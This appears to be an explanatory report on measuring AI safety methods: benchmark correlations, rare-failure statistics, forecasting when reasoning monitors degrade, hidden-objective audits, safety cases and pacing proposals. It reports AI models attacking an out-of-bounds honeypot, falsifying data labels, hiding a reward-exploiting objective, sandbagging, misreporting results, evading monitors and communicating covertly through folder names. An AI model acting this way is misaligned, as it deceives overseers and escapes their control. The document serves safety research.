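| Correct answers despite misleading examples (AdvDemonstration) | 0.75 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval 2) | 0.55 |
| Avoiding the pursuit of power in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | 0.46 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | 0.29 |
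| Refusing cybercrime requests (HarmBench) | −0.07 |
| Resisting prompt injection (CyberSecEval 2) | −0.17 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.73 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.87 |

The benchmarks at the top mostly test whether a model knows the right answer. A model can score well on moral questions because it knows what people consider right, regardless of how it would act as an agent. A company could therefore point to a higher ETHICS score as progress on safety when it had only trained a larger model.

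A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. Ren and colleagues consider it good news when a real safety problem shrinks as models improve, and they recommend focusing research on the problems that don't. They also want safety training to strengthen the correlation where it is weak. On the cyberattack refusals, the correlation was −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models, so chat training seems to have turned general ability from a disadvantage into an advantage. A low correlation can also mislead, since the benchmark may just be too noisy to detect progress.

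Scores on tests of resistance to attack tended to correlate more with capability when the attacks were fixed than when they adapted to the model. Developers who rely on fixed attacks may therefore see steady gains from scale that would not noticeably hinder adaptive attackers.

These correlations come from models more than two years old, and they could change with a different selection of models. But more recent evidence on jailbreaks is consistent with them. AISI's R² of 0.097 between science scores and resistance to attack corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

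OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, out-of-bounds target as a honeypot. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Success at the real tasks can't explain the difference, because Astra solved only 1.3% of them. Evaluation awareness might explain it, because OpenAI found much more metagaming in these tests than in its simulated coding work. Most of Astra's metagaming was about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

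### Saturated tests and rare failures

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Astra has already reached 99.99% on the test that checks whether users can override a developer's instructions, so a safer model could hardly score higher.

Perfect scores leave a further question, which is how high the failure rate could be without showing up. As with a monitor's missed cases, setting the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with them at 95% confidence:

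p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, p is 0.99%, so the tester can conclude that the rate is probably below 1%. The table shows what that could mean for a company whose agents complete 10 million runs a month.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures a month could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

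Evaluation awareness weakens these limits. Suppose a model recognises the test in 41.1% of runs, the rate at which Astra voiced suspicion at very high effort, and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 177 of 300 clean trials would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit for runs without suspicion would be 1.7%.

The limits also apply only to situations like the ones tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels during a simulated research task in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Allowing for random variation, Astra's true rate is between about 0.10% and 0.27%, so the improvement over Sol is not due to chance. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra produced none. That is strong evidence about Astra's behaviour when the prompt includes the explanation, but the 17 failures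 show that the result does not carry over to prompts without it. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in a model so aware of being tested are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

Comparing two models takes even more runs when both seldom fail. If a new model halves the rate of serious misbehaviour from 0.1% to 0.05%, a tester needs about 47,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI's coding simulation was about the right size, with 54,218 tasks, and produced 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Few outside testers could afford a simulation of that size.

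At such low rates, a large share of a grader's flags can be false. So far, the only flags in OpenAI's most severe category, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, have been false positives and artificial cases made to test the monitor. Someone therefore has to read the flagged runs, and that person can also make mistakes. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had flagged for cheating by Fable 5.2, the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code.

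When misbehaviour is rare, testers also have few real cases for testing monitors. At Astra's rate of 0.17%, collecting 300 real examples of falsified labels would take about 176,000 runs. Testers therefore often tell a model to misbehave. As with deception probes, a monitor may then do well on the instructed cases but miss the spontaneous ones.

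## Measuring when a method will fail, and acting on the result

A good test result shows that a method works on one model at one time. A company that depends on a monitor also has to know how quickly the monitor is becoming less effective and whether a replacement will be ready before the current one fails.

### Estimating how long a method will last

Suppose a company's agents complete 1 million runs a month, about 10 of them harmful. The company can tolerate missing two harmful runs a month, so its monitor needs a true positive rate of at least 80%. The company has tested the monitor on three generations of agents at the same false positive rate.

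| Agent's time horizon | True positive rate | Log-odds of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 98% | 3.89 |
| 8 hours | 95% | 2.94 |
| 16 hours | 88% | 1.99 |

The monitor still passes on the newest agent, with eight percentage points to spare. The last column shows how long that margin will last. It converts each rate to log-odds, which in this example fall by the same amount with every doubling of the horizon:

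ln(TPR/(1 − TPR)) = a − b × log₂(H)

H is the time horizon, a sets the starting level, and b is the loss per doubling, here 0.95. The monitor's limit of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the monitor will reach it after (1.99 − 1.39)/0.95, or 0.63 doublings. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a little over two months away. If a better monitor takes six months to build and test, the company should have started work when the current one was still catching 95%.

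Real measurements would be noisier. With 300 harmful test cases, a measured rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so three such measurements give only a rough estimate of the slope. A careful company would plan for the steepest decline consistent with its data.

The trend can also change, as it did when GPT-6 Astra exceeded the forecast for silent reasoning within three months. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that new training procedures, new data sources or further scaling could damage monitorability, so a developer needs a separate curve for each. Curves over attacker and defender compute serve the same purpose for jailbreak filters.

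A falling detection rate is a late warning because the property the monitor depends on has already changed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in those properties directly. For a reasoning monitor, that means publishing the no-CoT time horizon and CoT controllability with every release. METR also wants to track how capable agents are of sabotage, because a mediocre monitor may be good enough for an agent that is bad at sabotage. These measurements are most useful during training, while the developer can still change course.

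### Models with planted flaws

Audits look for problems that nobody has described in advance, so they are harder to score than monitors. One solution is to train a model with a hidden flaw and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, while the others also had its weights and training data.

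Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%, so one contest is weak evidence of how reliable an audit is. It is more informative about how access affects an audit. An audit through the public interface might have missed this flaw, so a company that cites an outside audit as evidence should state what the auditors could examine.

To learn how long auditing will keep working, researchers could plant the same flaw in each new generation of models and give fresh teams the same number of hours to find it. They would also have to include models without the flaw. In AISI's sandbagging contest, the auditors wrongly suspected every model that was not sandbagging, and a test with only sandbagging models would have missed these false positives.

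A drop in the teams' success rate would be a clear warning. A steady rate would be weaker evidence that their methods still work, because flaws that develop by accident may not resemble the ones researchers plant.

### What a safety case would contain

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written partly by AISI staff, gives a worked template for arguing that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, picks test tasks to represent each, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to make it succeed.

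That argument no longer holds once the model starts to pass the tests. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so it cannot use the argument for that model. A developer in that position has to base its argument on the model's alignment or on safeguards such as monitoring. The table sketches such a case for the invented company above. Its main claim is that at most two harmful runs a month will go unstopped.

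| Claim | Evidence | Measured change that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 runs a month are harmful | Large simulations and checks of real runs | The upper estimate passes 10 |
| The monitor catches at least 80% of them | 300 known harmful runs, some built to beat the monitor | The lower end of the 95% interval drops below 80% |
| The agent cannot evade the monitor on purpose | The same tests, with the agent told to evade it | Detection in these tests drops below 80% |
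| Harmful plans leave readable traces | No-CoT horizon, controllability and action-only tests | The agent completes the harmful tasks with neither its reasoning nor its actions giving it away |
| The agent behaves in tests as it does in use | Comparison of simulated and real runs | The agent voices suspicion much more often in simulations than in real work |
| Staff stop flagged runs in time | Unannounced drills | Harm occurs in a drill before anyone stops the run |

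The company can invalidate this safety case just by running the agent more often. If the number of runs grows tenfold, there will be 100 harmful runs a month, and the monitor will have to catch 98% of them to miss only two. A safety case therefore needs a limit on the number of runs as well as limits on the model.

Astra would fail parts of this case. When told to underperform and evade OpenAI's reasoning monitor, it mostly escaped detection. It also said it suspected it was being tested far more often in simulated coding than models did in the real work. The monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning detected every successful attack on the decoy system, so a case for Astra would have to rely on that monitor and cover only harm that is visible in actions.

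Jakub Pachocki wants evidence of this kind to determine how fast companies proceed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he proposes building safety cases step by step for more capable systems. He also proposes turning companies' voluntary safety frameworks into widely mandated requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he thinks safety cases are the wrong way to control the pace of AI development at present. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company might misjudge how quickly it could stop even if it knew exactly where the edge was. Blocking dangerous releases also does not prevent the theft of unreleased research. His most serious objection is that nobody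 knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy commercial pressure, and he expects dangerous work to continue "with a stamp of approval".

Trend measurements partly address the point about braking, because they let a company set its trigger at 95% instead of 80%. They don't address the point about compelling cases, since the claims about evasion and behaviour in tests are the weakest in the table and get harder to support as models improve. A written safety case would still have an advantage over a general promise, because it would have to state a limit, and outsiders could then tell when a model had crossed it. OpenAI, for example, has said it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit that it does not specify.

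### Repairing a method or adding others

When a method weakens, the least disruptive response is to protect the property it depends on. For reasoning monitors, *CoT Monitoring* suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", in this case the performance they give up by not training the reasoning directly. OpenAI decided early not to train the reasoning directly. Pachocki writes that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to make that reasoning presentable.

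Developers have found this rule hard to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that during some training of recent OpenAI models, the models awarding scores could read the reasoning. Anthropic made the same mistake with several Claude models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6.

A company can follow the rule perfectly, training only its model's answers, and still lose readable reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may come to write its reasoning the same way. And because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning. The paper offers a mitigation for each problem.

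In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal grounds that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not gain capability by giving up the ability to scrutinise it. But better training practices can't stop models from needing less written reasoning, so design rules will probably only delay the loss of monitorability.

Developers can also add layers. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same cases. If two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share of harmful cases that both miss is

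m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases will together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second monitor adds nothing. A developer who multiplies the separate miss rates may therefore get a combined rate that is several times too low. Developers can avoid this error by running all the layers of defense on the same harmful cases and counting the cases that all of them miss. They need to repeat the test for each new model, because both the miss rates and the correlation may rise.

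### Formal guarantees

A proof of safety would hold however capable the system became, unlike methods that lose effectiveness as capability grows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

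For an agent that manages a customer database, the specification might require that no customer record leave the company's network, and the world model would describe the database, the network and every command the agent can give. The proof would cover every route out of the network that the world model includes, but none that the designers left out. The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through the names of folders in a software store, a route that few designers would have thought of.

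The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the world is described, and an accurate description is far easier to write for a database than for a hospital or a conversation. "Harm" is also much harder to specify than "no record leaves the network". Certificates for image classifiers, the most developed guarantees of this general kind for neural networks, cover only very small changes to a picture and take thousands of runs to compute. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded a programme under Dalrymple to build tools for the wider approach.

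Proving something about a large model's own behaviour is harder still. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise to unfamiliar situations, and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Formal methods are more promising for checking what a model produces, such as a program or a configuration file, before anyone uses it. These checks could take over some of the monitor's tasks well before they replaced the monitor.

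### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If none of these repairs is ready in time, a developer can slow down. Pachocki argued in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

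Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Its logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average over all tokens of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers compute the loss before reinforcement learning, so it describes the pretrained model that a product like Astra is built on.

OpenAI also published the figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity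 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test text is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is illusory.

A limit on how far training can lower perplexity would especially appeal to anyone who relies on reasoning monitors. Training that lowers perplexity probably also teaches models to reason silently, and Pachocki lists better pretraining among the reasons that reasoning monitors are weakening. The limit would restrain that cause directly, and companies that wanted better results would have to get more of them from reasoning that models write down.

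In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the details.

Kaplan's most concrete objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap set at GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the capability that OpenAI's models gained in that time.

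Companies could also avoid the limit by raising their loss on purpose without weakening the model. And a cap on pretraining would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A perplexity cap might therefore slow the growth of silent reasoning but speed up the growth of that control, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

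Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Evasion is the most relevant to whether a monitor still works. It is also the hardest to measure, because a model that is good at evading monitoring might deliberately do badly on the test.

### How much a perplexity cap would slow progress

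Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would get around a cap. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where the score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The constant c is the yearly gain among models with the same perplexity, and it came out at 6.9 points. The best public models as a whole gained 13.3 points a year. The ratio is 52%, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%, so a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It made little difference whether he measured perplexity on code or on ordinary web text, which weakens the complaint that OpenAI chose a flattering dataset.

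Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to the leading companies. With pretraining capped, they would move money and staff into reinforcement learning, where gains might then come faster.

The AI Futures Project supports the cap with reservations. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a company could cheat. If a model never writes the letter Z, it gives Z a probability of zero. Since −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new way of splitting text into tokens was an honest design choice.

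Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call an overhang, in which researchers go on discovering better training methods during the cap without using them in large models. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit algorithmic progress as well. They still prefer the cap to doing nothing, because it would give people more time and establish a standard that developers could improve. Pachocki has not said who would judge whether a company had met the milestone, and Larsen and colleagues want a third party to do it.

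### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

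Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also paused model launches and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models. According to Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the pause covers general releases of new frontier models and will last until the company's misuse filters improve.

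*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much each measure would postpone two milestones. The project estimates that the training delay would have a small effect.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
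| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group's model estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time. All these figures come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that every company adopts it in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement.

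The two sides are partly measuring different things. Amodei said he wanted to make the next model more secure and better aligned, and six weeks of work on that could help a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But if the aim is to give researchers time to replace failing monitors, the forecasters' measure is the right one. By that measure, delaying one training run until January adds very little time, too little to finish a replacement that takes six months.

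The underlying disagreement is about how much time the work needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

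Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, make one of the more specific proposals. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%.

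Counting chips is easier for an auditor than judging a safety case, and a cap on compute does not depend on anyone noticing that a monitor has failed. A cap also creates an overhang, because a company could switch the compute back. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.
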